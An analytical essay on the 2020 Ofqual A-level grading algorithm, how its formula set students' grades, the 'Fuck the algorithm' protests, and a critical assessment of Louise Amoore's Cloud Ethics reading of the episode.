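# Louise Amoore on the 2020 A-level grading algorithm and the "Fuck the algorithm" protests

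## How did the 2020 grading algorithm work, and why did students protest?

In August 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical formula to set school-leavers' A-level grades because the pandemic had stopped them from sitting the exams. The formula lowered about four in ten of the grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested in the streets, some chanting "Fuck the algorithm", and the calculated grades were withdrawn four days after results day. Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University who wrote *Cloud Ethics* (2020), saw the protests as a new kind of political claim, a refusal to let a calculation settle an open future. How convincing her reading is depends partly on how the formula treated individual students.

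A-levels are the exams that most university applicants in England take at about 18, usually in three subjects. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for ungraded. Universities make most of their offers before the exams, on condition that the applicant gets certain grades, such as an A and two Bs. An applicant who falls one grade short in one subject can lose the place. In 2020, about 275,000 students were waiting for about 718,000 A-level grades.

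On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Parliament that the summer's exams would not go ahead. On 31 March he sent the regulator, Ofqual, a formal direction asking that grades be standardised across schools and that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". In its technical report on the model, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), Ofqual gave the second request as a reason against deliberately lenient grading, even though it accepted that giving students too low a grade would do more harm than giving them too high a one.

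### What the teachers sent in

For every student in every subject, schools supplied a centre assessed grade, which was the grade the school judged the student would have achieved had the exam taken place ("centre" is exam-board language for a school or college). They also supplied a rank order of the students in each subject, from strongest to weakest. Ofqual told schools not to disclose the grades or the rankings to students or parents, to spare teachers the pressure.

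Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of their students far more than the grades they submitted. Earlier research suggested that teachers' predictions are too high about a third of the time, right about half the time and too low about a sixth of the time, yet they correlate fairly strongly with real results (between 0.76 and 0.85). A teacher who overrates every student by one grade can still rank them correctly. If Ofqual had awarded the submitted grades unchanged, the share of A* grades would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at A or above from 25.2% to 37.7%. The year before, the share at A or above had changed by about one percentage point. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day.

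The better argument for standardising grades was fairness between schools. Lockdown had left no chance to train teachers to a common standard, so students at schools that graded cautiously would have lost out to those at schools that graded generously. Ofqual called this fairness the key purpose of standardising, ahead of holding down grades nationally.

### From a school's past to a student's grade

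Ofqual built the standardisation model, which the press called "the algorithm". It was rules-based, meaning that people wrote its steps in advance. The exam boards then carried out those steps for each subject at each school.

For A-levels, the exam boards started by pooling a school's results in a subject from 2017, 2018 and 2019 and calculating what percentage of its students had reached each grade or better.

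Ofqual then adjusted the school's historical results in case the 2020 class was stronger or weaker than earlier classes. It judged this by prior attainment, which at A-level meant average results at GCSE, the exams pupils sit at about 16. Ofqual sorted students nationally into ten bands by GCSE score and recorded how each band went on to do in the A-level subject. In Ofqual's example subject, 78.6% of the top band got an A or better, compared with 1.1% of the bottom band. Ofqual used these national rates to predict results for the school's 2020 class and for its 2017–19 classes, then moved the school's historical results up or down according to the difference between the two predictions.

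For large groups the calculation at each grade was:

P = C + r(q − p)

- P is the percentage of the 2020 class who are to receive that grade or better.
- C is the percentage of the school's 2017–19 students who achieved that grade or better.
- q is the percentage of the 2020 class whom one would expect to reach it, going by their GCSEs and the national pattern.
- p is the same expectation for the 2017–19 students.
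- r is the proportion of students whose GCSE records the boards could match, either for 2020 or for the earlier years, whichever proportion is lower.

If the boards could match nobody, r is zero and the school's past results simply carry over.

Suppose 10% of a school's past students got the top grade. Their GCSE results implied that 20% would, and the new class's results imply that 30% will. The boards can match 80% of the students to their GCSE results. Then P = 10 + 0.8 × (30 − 20), which is 18%. In a class of 25, that is 4.5 students, so four or five get the top grade, whatever their teachers proposed. If the teachers proposed ten, five or six get a lower grade.

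The boards used the rank order to assign the predicted grades to individual students. They gave the top grade to the first four or five names, the next grade to the next few, and so on down the list. A student's own GCSE results went into the prediction for the class rather than directly setting her grade, and her place in the ranking determined which of the predicted grades she received.

The algorithm could give a student a U for being ranked last in the class. Ofqual's illustration has a school with 35 students in 2020 and 89 over the previous three years, of whom four were ungraded. After the adjustment, the formula puts 96.9% of the 2020 class at an E or better. That is 34 students, so the student ranked thirty-fifth gets a U.

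The boards then adjusted grades nationally. They gave each student a notional mark, based on the ranking and on how close the student was to a grade boundary, and set cut-off points so that each subject's results were close to a national prediction. This step could move a student near a boundary by a grade even though nothing about her or her school had changed.

If nobody at a school got an A* in 2017–19 and the new class has much the same GCSE record as the earlier ones, then C is zero, q − p is about zero, and so P is about zero. Unless the national step makes a small adjustment, the school's best student cannot get an A*, however good she is. Schools also got no credit for improving. Ofqual considered giving it but decided against it because sustained improvement is rare. In its GCSE data, only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national change two years running. That seems a reasonable judgement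 about schools in general, but it didn't help students at the few schools that were improving steadily.

### Small groups

A percentage based on three or four students means very little, so Ofqual treated small groups differently. It measured a group's size by the harmonic mean of its 2020 entry and its total entry over the earlier years. (The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which is closer to the smaller number.) If the mean was below 5, students kept their centre assessed grades. From 5 to 15, the boards blended the teachers' distribution of grades with the statistical one, giving the teachers' less weight as the mean rose. Above 15, the boards used only the statistical distribution. The common summary that groups under 15 kept their teachers' grades is therefore wrong.

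In a school that enters the same number of students every year, this harmonic mean is one and a half times the class size. A class of three therefore kept its teachers' grades. A class of six got a blend of 60% teachers' grades and 40% statistics, and in a class of ten or more the teachers' grades had no weight.

Because teachers' grades were generally high, students who kept them instead of receiving the formula's grades tended to do better. Ofqual expected this and could have offset it by lowering everyone else's grades slightly. It chose not to, because that would have penalised students in large classes for the higher grades in small ones. The effect varied widely by subject. In Latin, 72.4% of schools had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of students at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction. In maths, only 9.1% of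 schools had such small groups, and the share was 0.4 percentage points higher than predicted.

### The test against 2019

Ofqual chose this model after testing 11 candidates, using each to predict 2019 grades from earlier years' data and comparing the predictions with students' actual grades. The chosen approach and its close variants were consistently among the most accurate. It was also the most practical, because some of the other models could not be computed at all for certain subjects, and four exam boards had to apply the same method to more than 150 qualifications in time for August. For 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model put more than 90% of students within one grade of their actual 2019 result, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject. Ofqual judged the model's accuracy broadly comparable with how often examiners, in ordinary marking, arrive at the grade a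 senior examiner would have given.

However, this test had a flaw. The model required teachers' rankings of their students, and nobody had collected these in 2019, so Ofqual used the order of the students' actual 2019 marks. That order came from the very results the model was supposed to predict, so it amounted to a perfect ranking, which real teachers could not have supplied. The test therefore measured how well the model predicted a school's spread of grades, and left out every case in which a teacher ranks two students the wrong way round. Ofqual concedes in passing that its comparison with normal marking holds "when assuming that the rank orders submitted by centres are correct". Accuracy in 2020 was almost certainly lower than the test suggested, though nobody can say by how much, because the exams never took place. "Within one grade" is also a lenient standard when a university wants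 an A and the student has a B.

### Results day and after

Results came out on 13 August. About 280,000 A-level grades, or 39.1%, were lower than the centre assessed grades submitted by teachers. Of all grades, 35.6% were lowered by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, while 58.7% were unchanged and 2.2% were raised. Ofqual's executive summary correctly reported that 96.4% of grades were the same as the teachers' or within one grade of them, but that figure includes the grades lowered by one.

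Overall, the share of grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points on 2019. It rose by 4.7 points at independent (private) schools, from 43.9% to 48.6%, but by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which are mostly state-funded, from 20.5% to 20.8%.

These figures strongly influenced the public mood, but people have read too much into them. The formula did not take the type of school into account, and it seldom raised anyone above the teachers' grade; the private schools' gain is measured against their own results from the year before. Comprehensive schools, the ordinary non-selective state secondaries, gained about as much in proportion to their earlier results (19.8% to 21.8%). Colleges were the exception, probably because of class size. Small classes are more common in private schools and big ones in colleges, and the statistical adjustment applied in full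 to big classes. Ofqual pointed out that changes differ between types of school in any year, and it found no evidence, when it analysed results by sex, ethnicity and social background, that the process had introduced bias. But those findings were about averages, and did not address the complaint of a student who got a B when her school had put down an A, and whose grade was based on other people's exam results and a list she had not seen.

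She also had little chance to prepare an objection. Ofqual had released a film and a factsheet about the model, but it told schools on 27 July, in its *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020), that it would publish the precise details only on results days.

The government's position weakened quickly. On 11 August Scotland, which had run a similar exercise, went back to teachers' estimates. On 12 August Williamson promised that students in England could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published the criteria for such appeals on 15 August and suspended them within hours. The same day Williamson said there would be "no U-turn, no change". On 16 August students demonstrated in London, where the chant against the algorithm was one of several slogans. On 17 August Ofqual decided to award the centre assessed grades after all, and Williamson agreed.

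Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students then received the higher of their centre assessed grade, which came from their teachers, and their calculated grade. Most accounts say that everyone received their teachers' grades, leaving out the few students who kept a higher grade from the model. About 15,000 applicants who had missed their first-choice university offer on the calculated grades now met its conditions. Some universities no longer had room for them, and Durham, where Amoore works, offered students money to defer for a year.

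## What did Amoore say the students were claiming?

On 19 August 2020, two days after Ofqual dropped the calculated grades, the Guardian published a column by Amoore titled "Why 'Ditch the algorithm' is the future of political protest". Most of her research is on borders and state security, where governments use data to decide which travellers look risky. According to Durham University's *International research centre launches to explore impact of AI and algorithms* (2025), she leads the university's new Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life.

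This account of the column relies only on other people's descriptions of it and Amoore's own later remarks. Benjamin (2022), in *#FuckTheAlgorithm*, a study of the slogan, quotes her as seeing "algorithms as objects of protest [...] a decade earlier than I imagined". So she had expected people to march against an algorithm, but not until about 2030. Benjamin also cites several other commentators who saw the protests as a first or a defining battle.

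Amoore's column stood out for its account of the students' grievance. A year later, Fleur Johns, a law professor at UNSW Sydney, summarised it to her by saying that the young people had tried to block the algorithm's "ability to write their future", not to improve the algorithm. Amoore gives her own summary in one sentence of a footnote to her reply to reviewers, in a 2021 forum on her book that the geographers Dwyer and O'Grady organised for *The AAG Review of Books*. She places the harm beyond bias or source code, "in the inference of futures that deny personhood and potentiality".

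Amoore uses "potentiality" to mean what a person might yet do or become, which past data cannot settle. In the Eurozine interview *The politics of artificial intelligence*, she distinguishes it from probability by describing it as exceeding any calculation of what is possible. On that definition, a formula that gave a student a 5% chance of an A* would respect the student's potentiality no more than one that gave them a B.

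Amoore gives her fullest account of the episode in an online conversation with Johns on 21 September 2021 (UNSW Centre for Ideas, *Cloud Ethics*, 2021). She says she was interested in how the teenagers responded. In her account, they wanted the algorithm gone, rather than saying "fix this algorithm, make it fairer". She took them to be objecting to the idea that anyone could calculate what they would go on to achieve. Speaking as one of them, she asks how she will ever achieve what she has not yet achieved if she is supposedly already known from the past performance of others. She calls this a moment when "the cloud ethics broke the surface", where cloud ethics is her name for an approach that looks for the alternatives an algorithm's single answer has excluded.

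Amoore calls the formula's discrimination "very overt" but says that the harm was "not just" that. She claims the students suffered a second harm, which someone who looked only for bias would miss.

### Repairing an algorithm or refusing it

Other critics of the formula would have accepted a better one, or a better way of introducing one. Jones and Safak (2020), writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute the day after the government's U-turn, argued that a standardisation algorithm could in principle have been an effective answer to a problem with "no good options". They concluded that public bodies should deploy algorithms more openly and accountably, and include more people in the process.

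*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on the concept of algorithmic bias, defends more of what Ofqual did. It accepts predicting exam results from a school's history, and finds it reasonable to adjust teachers' grades by how far they have differed from exam results in the past, provided that the staff and their grading habits are fairly stable. It objects that the formula held each school too closely to its previous pattern of grades, which is unfair when a score should reflect individual achievement. A regulator who agreed could design a looser formula that, for example, corrected a school's habit of predicting half a grade too high without ruling out an A* for its best student.

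Amoore thinks a redesign of this kind would miss the point, because the students were refusing the calculation itself. The sociologist Daan Kolkman drew almost the opposite lesson from the same protests in LSE's *F**k the algorithm* (2020). He argues that people who develop algorithms are prone to bias and to getting stuck in one way of thinking, however hard they try, so they are unlikely to see their own mistakes. The students, parents, teachers and journalists who put pressure on the government formed what he calls "a critical audience", and he sees the protests as an example of how a society can hold its algorithms to account. His argument suggests that officials should look for critics earlier next time, whereas Amoore's raises the question of whether they should use such an algorithm again.

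Amoore's usual argument against relying on correction does not apply to the exam formula. Earlier in the conversation with Johns, she asks where anyone would begin to correct a machine learning algorithm, which derives its rules from patterns in data and keeps adjusting them as it processes new data. She also says that such an algorithm has to give some signals more weight than others, so nobody can make it neutral. But the exam formula did not learn as it ran. Ofqual could have changed one step, run it again and seen exactly whose grades moved. If refusing the formula was the right response, it must be because of the harm to potentiality rather than the difficulty of correcting it.

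Amoore does see some value in correcting algorithms. She calls a legal challenge to the Home Office's visa algorithm "necessary" but "insufficient", and her remarks on the exams suggest she takes much the same view of making the grading formula fairer.

### The argument in steps

Amoore was speaking in a conversation and did not set out a formal argument. She moved freely between two claims, one about what the students said and one about what the formula did to them.

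1. The students called for the government to scrap the algorithm and did not ask for adjustments.
2. People who object only to a formula's unfairness ask for a fairer formula.
3. So the students were objecting to something besides unfairness, namely that someone had treated their futures as calculable.

The claim about harm needs different premises.

1. What a student will go on to achieve is open, and no record of the past settles it.
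2. For most students, the formula decided which grades were available largely from the results of earlier students at the same school.
3. In doing so it treated an open future as already known.
4. To treat a person's future as known in this way harms her, whether or not it also puts her group at a disadvantage.
5. So the formula did the students a harm that would have remained even without the discrimination.

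Amoore's account of what the students were claiming could be wrong even if her account of the harm is right, and vice versa. The formula might have done the harm she describes even if every protester only wanted their teacher's grade back, since people can suffer a harm without having a name for it. The students might also have believed her whole account of the harm and been mistaken. Amoore treats their demand as an example of the harm, but their chant can show at most what they thought.

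The second premise of the argument about the students' demand is the doubtful one. Students with an ordinary complaint about unfairness might also have demanded that the formula be scrapped, especially in a week when universities were filling their places and there was no time to build a new formula. The demand is consistent with Amoore's reading but doesn't establish it.

The argument about harm depends mostly on its fourth premise. If Ofqual had found a formula that lowered the same share of grades at private schools, comprehensives and colleges, much of the complaint about discrimination would no longer apply. But the best student at a school where nobody had recently got an A* would probably still be unable to get one. In an ordinary year she could have done better in the exam than anyone expected, but in 2020 she lost that chance because of how earlier students had done. Comparing averages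 between types of school would not reveal that loss. Amoore is persuasive here, and her point does not require any view about machine learning or the future of protest.

Amoore is less clear about what exactly the wrong is. Sometimes she objects to judging a student on "the past performance of others", and sometimes to reducing a student's potential to a single output. An ordinary A-level exam also does the second, since it turns two years of study into one letter, which universities then use to guess how the student will cope with a degree. If that reduction is what does the harm, the exams the students were angry about losing would have harmed them too.

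The narrower objection, to judging people by other people's results, counts against the formula but not against exams. But taken strictly, it also rules out using a school's past results to correct its teachers' grades, even to achieve the fairness between schools that Ofqual wanted. Amoore does not tell Johns how she would weigh that fairness against the harm to potentiality, and the case for refusal is incomplete without an answer.

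### What she did not claim

When Johns asked her to explain why the protests were a turning point and an instance of cloud ethics, Amoore first cautioned that the exam algorithm "was not a machine learning algorithm". It was an old-fashioned, rules-based one, whereas her book is about machine learning. She thought this had helped the students, because computer scientists and teachers could to some extent work out how the formula produced its grades, which made the discrimination fairly clear.

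Her own description of that discrimination is inaccurate in places. She says that groups of fewer than 20 students kept their teachers' grades, but the real limit was far lower. She says that the formula fitted results to a bell curve, but it started from each school's past spread of grades, whatever its shape. She also says that schools in the most deprived areas were hit hardest, which Ofqual's own analysis did not support. She is right that small classes helped private schools, but the figures are a better source than her account for how the formula discriminated. Her argument about potentiality doesn't depend on these details, because it would apply even if the formula had treated every type of school alike.

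The reservation about machine learning matters more when we draw conclusions from the protests about other algorithms. A student in 2020 could point to her school's recent results and say that they had capped her grade. Someone turned down by a neural network, a machine learning system built from many layers of simple calculations, may have nothing so definite to point to. The protests are therefore weak evidence that people will protest against algorithms whose decisions are harder to trace, even if the harm is the same.

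Amoore was also uneasy about who was getting the attention. She says her "first thought" was that many groups in Britain had suffered the consequences of this kind of system for a very long time, and that now it was affecting "a particular group". This changes what she can mean by a turning point, because both the injustice and the use of algorithms in public decisions existed before August 2020, when a great many people noticed them. She first uses the image of something breaking the surface to describe the public's shock on finding that an algorithm was setting exam grades, and only later in the conversation applies it to cloud ethics.

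Amoore keeps the phrase "turning point" when Johns puts it to her, but immediately adds that "there are many of these". This is much more modest than the column's title, which calls "Ditch the algorithm" the future of political protest. She may have become more cautious in the year between the two, or the title may always have been bolder than the column, since newspapers usually write their own headlines.

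Amoore does not offer the students' example as a plan, and she tells Johns that she is not calling for a particular programme of resistance to algorithmic decisions. She wants people to pay attention to the "deeper effects" of reducing a person's potential to one output, whether that person is claiming asylum or sitting exams. She says she also deliberately set out no political project in her book. She hoped that readers would find their own uses for its ideas, and was pleased when artists wrote to her about work that would show how fragile an algorithm's output is. In her reply to the reviewers she goes slightly further, aligning herself with strategies that refuse to infer people's futures by calculation, but she does not say when officials should give up an algorithm or what they should use instead.

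Emily Gilbert, a geographer at the University of Toronto, had asked in Dwyer and O'Grady's forum whether Amoore's close attention to algorithms makes it harder to think about "refusal beyond the algorithm itself". Gilbert was writing about the book in general, but her question also applies to the exams, because the formula was only one way of obeying Gavin Williamson's direction to keep grades in line with earlier years. Students who refused the formula but not his direction could have faced another method with the same target.

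## How does this reading follow from Cloud Ethics?

Duke University Press published *Cloud Ethics* in May 2020, three months before A-level results day, so Amoore wrote it without the exams in mind. The book is about machine learning, mostly neural networks, in settings such as border control, policing and surgery. She later applied only some of its ideas to the exams. Others fit the grading formula about as well, and a few don't fit at all.

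### Propositions and weights

Amoore defines an algorithm as "an arrangement of propositions". She means that its result depends on a combination of claims about the world, any of which could have been different. In the UNSW Centre for Ideas conversation, she contrasts this with the common comparison to a recipe, which makes the result sound like the end of a fixed series of steps. Her example is a police force using facial recognition on a crowd of protesters. The system gives one face a score of 0.67. Before that number can make anyone a "person of interest", somebody has to decide what score is high enough and which data to search, perhaps including people's social media feeds, and the score doesn't show what they decided.

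She does not apply this definition to the exam formula, but it fits. The formula was a recipe, and each step rested on a claim, for instance that a school's next class would resemble its last three, or that teachers rank students better than they grade them. Some of the claims were hidden in numbers, such as Ofqual's cut-off of 15 for group size, which no statistical rule required. Because of that cut-off, teachers' grades had no weight in a school with a steady class of ten. If Ofqual had set it at 25 and kept the same kind of sliding scale, they would have counted for half.

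Amoore's view that no model can be neutral began during fieldwork with computer scientists who worked alongside a borders and immigration team. She was surprised to hear them talk about bias as a good thing. They meant the weights by which each unit in a neural network multiplies the signals it receives. Amoore concludes that nobody will ever be able to call an algorithm completely fair or non-discriminatory, because it must "discriminate between signals".

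That conclusion depends on two meanings of "discriminate", to distinguish and to treat unjustly. An examiner who gives marks for the argument and none for the handwriting discriminates between signals without treating anyone unjustly. In Dwyer and O'Grady's forum, Till Straube, a geographer at Goethe University Frankfurt, observed that the book often builds arguments on words with several meanings, such as "bias", and asked how far this was a deliberate method. Amoore replied that destabilising such a word also unsettles ways of thinking. That may be true, but a fact about an algorithm's weights still doesn't show that the algorithm is unfair.

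A more modest version of the argument holds, and it applies to the exams. Every formula favours some evidence over other evidence, so its designers have to defend the weights they chose and cannot just call it neutral. Ofqual checked for bias between groups, but this did not settle whether a school's record deserved so much weight. The teachers' grades that replaced the formula need defending too, since most of them were based on how a student would do on a good day.

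### Other people's data

The book's subtitle is *Algorithms and the Attributes of Ourselves and Others*. In *Machine learning political orders*, Amoore (2022) explains that she uses "attribute" for a slippage between a property that a computer finds in a cluster of data and a quality that people attribute to a person. If a police force uses machine learning to estimate the risk of releasing someone it has arrested, the estimate draws on many thousands of earlier custody decisions and their outcomes. The estimate looks like a fact about the person arrested, but it consists largely of what happened to other people.

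One person's data can also affect how a system later treats other people. Amoore told Johns that she had made a fuss in a supermarket that used facial recognition at the till. She tried to explain to the manager that deleting the image of her face wouldn't help, because the system would already have used it to adjust its match scores, and the adjustment would affect somebody else.

This idea fits the exams most closely of all, and Amoore applies it to them herself when she objects to judging students by "the attributes of others". In Ofqual's example, the student ranked last of 35 got a U because four of the school's 89 earlier students had been ungraded. If two of those four had got an E, the formula would have put about 99% of the new class at an E or better, up from 96.9%. That rounds to all 35 students, so the last one would have passed. The student's grade therefore depended on how two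 people she may never have met did in an exam up to three years earlier.

In this example, the slippage occurred when the rank order turned a statement about a group, that about 97% of a class will probably pass, into a statement about one student. With the custody model, by contrast, nobody could easily say which of the thousands of earlier cases had raised a particular person's score, or by how much.

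### The alternatives behind the answer

Amoore takes the phrase "the trace of the rejected alternative" from the novelist John Fowles, who reflected in his memoirs on the other ways a story might have gone. She saw a resemblance to how computer scientists build models. The forks are visible in a random forest, which combines many branching decision trees, but she thinks every model contains points where its makers chose one path with only partial knowledge of where the other led.

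She wants to recover those forks because companies sell governments the promise of an optimal answer, which is less convincing to anyone who can see what the makers discarded. Her example is a pandemic planning whiteboard on which someone had written "who do we not save?" Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the prime minister, released a photograph of it. Amoore takes this as a sign that a question about people's lives was becoming a parameter, a setting that modellers could adjust, though the photograph shows only that planners asked the question, not that any model answered it.

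The rejected alternatives are unusually easy to find in the case of the exams, though Amoore did not bring Fowles into her remarks on them. Ofqual described the other models it had tested and explained why it gave no credit for improvement. More important for the students, their schools had also submitted a grade for every one the algorithm calculated, and about 280,000 of the schools' grades were higher. This gave students a second decision to point to, which a refused visa applicant does not have.

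The idea of foreclosure builds on this. Amoore quotes the book's definition of a "double political foreclosure", whose first half is "the condensing of multiple potentials to a single output". Her *Doubtful Algorithms* describes how this happens in a neural network. The model may contain hundreds of millions of weights and a great deal of uncertainty, but it outputs one number between 0 and 1, and officials act on that number as though the uncertainty had gone.

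The second half of the reading concerns political claims. A system that recognises people only by attributes already in its data cannot recognise a demand that nobody has made before, and it would sort the people making that demand before anyone had listened to them. Amoore opens the book with a small company pitching to governments for protest surveillance work. She describes how a neural network extracted features from coverage of the 2015 Baltimore protests over Freddie Gray's death, including even the words on placards.

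Amoore's complaint that the formula reduced students' potentiality to an output repeats the first foreclosure almost word for word, and Andrew Dwyer made a similar link in the forum. The second foreclosure is harder to find in the exams. A student could not claim "I was about to do better than anyone from my school has done", because even if she ranked first, she could get only the best grade the formula allowed her school. In that narrow sense, the formula closed off a claim in advance. But it did not stop students from collectively demanding that it be scrapped, which they were doing in the street within three days of getting their results.

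As a remedy, Amoore calls for people "to demand that an account is given even where full accountability falls short" in The Good Robot podcast episode *Why Machine Learning is Political with Louise Amoore*. She draws on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that people can never give a complete account of themselves and that ethics has to start from this failure. In practice, demanding an account would mean asking how a system came about, including where its data came from and who moved its thresholds.

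Emily Gilbert worried in the same forum that this shifts attention to the design of algorithms and away from holding anyone to account for their effects. Amoore answered that partial accounts multiply the places where people can ask questions. She gave the example of Helsinki and Amsterdam, which had set up public registers of the algorithms they use, and said these registers were important but not enough. Her answer would be stronger if she said who must respond to the questions and what happens if the response is bad.

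People could ask for a full account of the exam formula, and Ofqual did publish its method, though late, in enough detail to recalculate a school's predicted grades by hand. The teachers' rankings are harder to explain. A teacher who ranked two similar students twelfth and thirteenth might not have been able to say why, and a grade boundary could fall between them. This supports Amoore's view that opacity is a problem people share with algorithms, though it may not be the example she would have chosen.

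### The visa algorithm

Just before discussing the exams with Johns, Amoore described an algorithm that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used to sort visa applications into high, medium and low risk. As Amoore tells it, nationality was one of the inputs and led the algorithm to score some applicants as high risk, which in effect automated the decision to refuse them. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the algorithm with the legal group Foxglove. They argued that nationality was a proxy for race, in breach of the Equality Act 2010, and the Home Office agreed to remove it.

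Amoore thinks such a challenge is necessary but insufficient, because a machine learning model can produce much the same result from the remaining data, such as an applicant's travel, family relationships or time spent outside the UK.

For example, suppose officials have refused 40% of applicants from country A and 10% from country B, and that equal numbers apply from each. Within each country, having travelled before makes no difference to the decision, but 80% of applicants from A have never travelled, compared with 20% from B. Across both countries, officials have therefore refused 34% of those who had never travelled and 16% of the rest. If a model is then trained on travel history alone, without nationality, it will assign a higher risk to people who have never travelled. On average it will give applicants from A a risk of about 30% and those from B about 20%. Removing nationality cuts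 the gap from 30 percentage points to about 11, which is a good reason to do it, but does not close it. With more inputs that differ between the two countries, the gap could widen again.

Amoore goes further, arguing that the model also creates new racialised groupings, clusters of "risky" people that match no category anyone fed in. That is possible, but she presents no outputs from the Home Office's tool to show it happened. She also doesn't explain how the tool was trained, though her argument depends on its having learned from data. It is also somewhat unclear what the Home Office conceded. Foxglove, whose announcement she cites, said the department would abandon the algorithm. If so, the challengers won something closer to what the students demanded than to a repair, and any remaining problem would lie in whatever replaced the algorithm.

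Amoore says that in a rules-based algorithm, unlike in the visa case, removing a racist input would arguably change the results substantially. The exam formula suggests that the contrast is less sharp. It had no input for social class or type of school to remove, yet its rule for small groups favoured private schools. A handwritten rule can contain a proxy for such attributes, just as a trained model can. The difference is that Ofqual knew which rule was responsible and could have rewritten it.

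### Starting from the answer

Amoore's 2022 article adds an idea she calls retroactive design, in which the makers of a system start with the output they want and adjust the model until its results come close. Her three examples of a desired output are a limit on immigration, the capacity of the health service, and "a distribution of grades in a pandemic exams algorithm".

Amoore had watched something similar in a laboratory. One of the computer scientists she interviewed for *Doubtful Algorithms* told her that he "plays with" his neural networks. He would take an experimental model to the border operations team in the building next door and test it against the outputs they had specified. The designers changed the model's weights and watched its risk scores move towards or away from the target.

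Amoore objects that the target settles the political question before anyone has debated it. The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze wrote that a problem always has the solution it deserves, meaning that the way people state a problem shapes the answers open to them. Amoore reverses this, so that "the solution gets the problem it deserves". If ministers start with a cap on immigration, they ask only which applicants to refuse instead of what a border is for.

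The exam formula fits this description well. Gavin Williamson set the target distribution before Ofqual had a model, and the exam boards' final adjustment pulled each subject's results towards a national prediction. The question of what each student had learned gave way to the question of who should get the limited number of As. Jones and Safak report that Jo-Anne Baird, a member of Ofqual's advisory group, said publicly that Ofqual had been directed to control grade inflation, and that this algorithm was the best available within those limits. They conclude that the choice of goals is political as well as technical. Amoore would agree, and on this point her theory explains the episode better than a complaint about bad statistics does.

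The connection between retroactive design and machine learning is less clear. Amoore presents retroactive design as a reversal that machine learning brought about, but a manager who must rate exactly a tenth of her staff "outstanding" works backwards in the same way without machine learning. "Target" also has two meanings. When engineers train a model, the target is usually the right answer for each example, such as whether an official refused a particular application. An immigration cap is instead a total that a government wants to reach, and a model can learn to predict refusals without anyone setting a cap. The exam formula had this second kind of target, a total to reach, so it illustrates her point better than many neural networks would.

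### A theory of machine learning and a formula written by hand

Amoore distinguishes firmly between the two kinds of algorithm. Her example of a written rule classes a credit applicant as high risk if their income and savings are both below set figures. In deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, a model may rely on features that no person would have thought to write down. Yet in her article she includes the exam formula among her examples of a "machine learning political order", without the reservation she made to Johns.

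Several of her arguments, including one about responsibility, depend on that line and do not apply to the grading algorithm. As Suryansu Guha explains in Theory, Culture & Society's *Louise Amoore, 'Cloud Ethics'*, she denies that we can learn from source code who is responsible for a machine learning system's actions, because the system goes on generating itself after its programmers have finished. That difficulty did not arise in August 2020, because Williamson had set the target, Ofqual had designed the formula, and both had put their decisions in writing.

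Another is her argument that machine learning systems are always being tested and learn from the people they are tested on. Amoore discusses Bridges, a man whose face South Wales Police scanned during a protest outside an arms fair in Cardiff in 2018. He won his case in the court of appeal in 2020, but she argues that deleting such data does not undo the adjustments the system has already made. She even thinks that such systems benefit from disorder, because unusual events give them more to learn from. The exam formula, by contrast, did not learn from the students who marched against it.

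The part of Cloud Ethics that doesn't depend on neural networks still applies to the grading algorithm. People choose the propositions and the weights in any formula. Any prediction about a person from group data relies on other people's attributes and reduces many possibilities to one result. Amoore seems comfortable applying her argument to older methods. On The Good Robot, she places machine learning in a centuries-long history that includes the bell curve and the idea of the average, and asks what harm such norms did to women and minorities. In her reply to the reviewers in Dwyer and O'Grady's forum, she says that older forms of tabulation, such as bookkeeping and statistical tables, also depended on invented regularities.

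So the book supports Amoore's reading of the exams mostly through its general claims about prediction, and very little through its claims about what is new in machine learning. This makes the reading easier to defend, because it doesn't matter that the grading formula couldn't learn, but it also makes the reading much broader. Anyone who accepts it has the beginnings of an objection to car insurers charging a careful 18-year-old more because of how other 18-year-olds drive, which insurers did long before they had neural networks.

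## Does her reading fit what the protesters said and what followed?

Amoore told Johns that the teenagers were not saying "Please adjust it, it's discriminatory". Their placards suggest she was partly right. Alongside "Fuck the algorithm", Benjamin records "I'm a student not a statistic", "people not postcodes" and a sign to the effect that poor does not mean stupid. Other protesters swore at the education secretary, Prime Minister Boris Johnson and the Conservative party. Nobody on Benjamin's list asks for a better formula, so Amoore has a point about the demand. But some students plainly were complaining of discrimination, and they also wanted the formula scrapped.

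The formula didn't use postcodes, so a student carrying the "People not postcodes" sign might have meant that poor areas fared worst, or that the results of people who lived near her had decided her grade. The second meaning is close to Amoore's objection to judging students by "the attributes of others", and "I'm a student not a statistic" is even closer. Benjamin doesn't say how many people carried each sign, so we can't tell which complaint was most common.

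There is little testimony from students. Bhopal and Myers surveyed 583 of them and interviewed another 53 between April and August 2020. *The algorithm will screw you* (Heaton, Nichele and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of tweets about the grades, summarises their study. Students from every type of school felt that the algorithm placed little or no value on their individual experience, and only 21% of those surveyed said they were happy with their results. This supports Amoore's reading more than the placards do, because it suggests that the grievance was not confined to students at schools that did badly. But students who felt overlooked as individuals did not necessarily think that their futures were impossible to predict.

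### Asking for the teachers' grades

Some of the tweets Heaton and colleagues collected said the government "must apply cags", meaning the teachers' centre assessed grades. Those grades were also predictions of how each student would have done in the exams, so people who demanded them were choosing a more generous predictor over the algorithm. Anyone who rejected prediction altogether would have had to ask for an exam, or for universities to admit students without grades.

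Amoore could reply that teachers and the formula predict grades very differently. A teacher has read the student's essays and may have noticed that she improved after Christmas, whereas the formula could take account of her work only through her place in the ranking. I think this reply defends Amoore's narrower claim, that students objected to being graded on other people's results. It doesn't defend her broader claim, that they objected to anyone claiming to know what they would achieve, because a teacher who predicts a grade also claims to know this.

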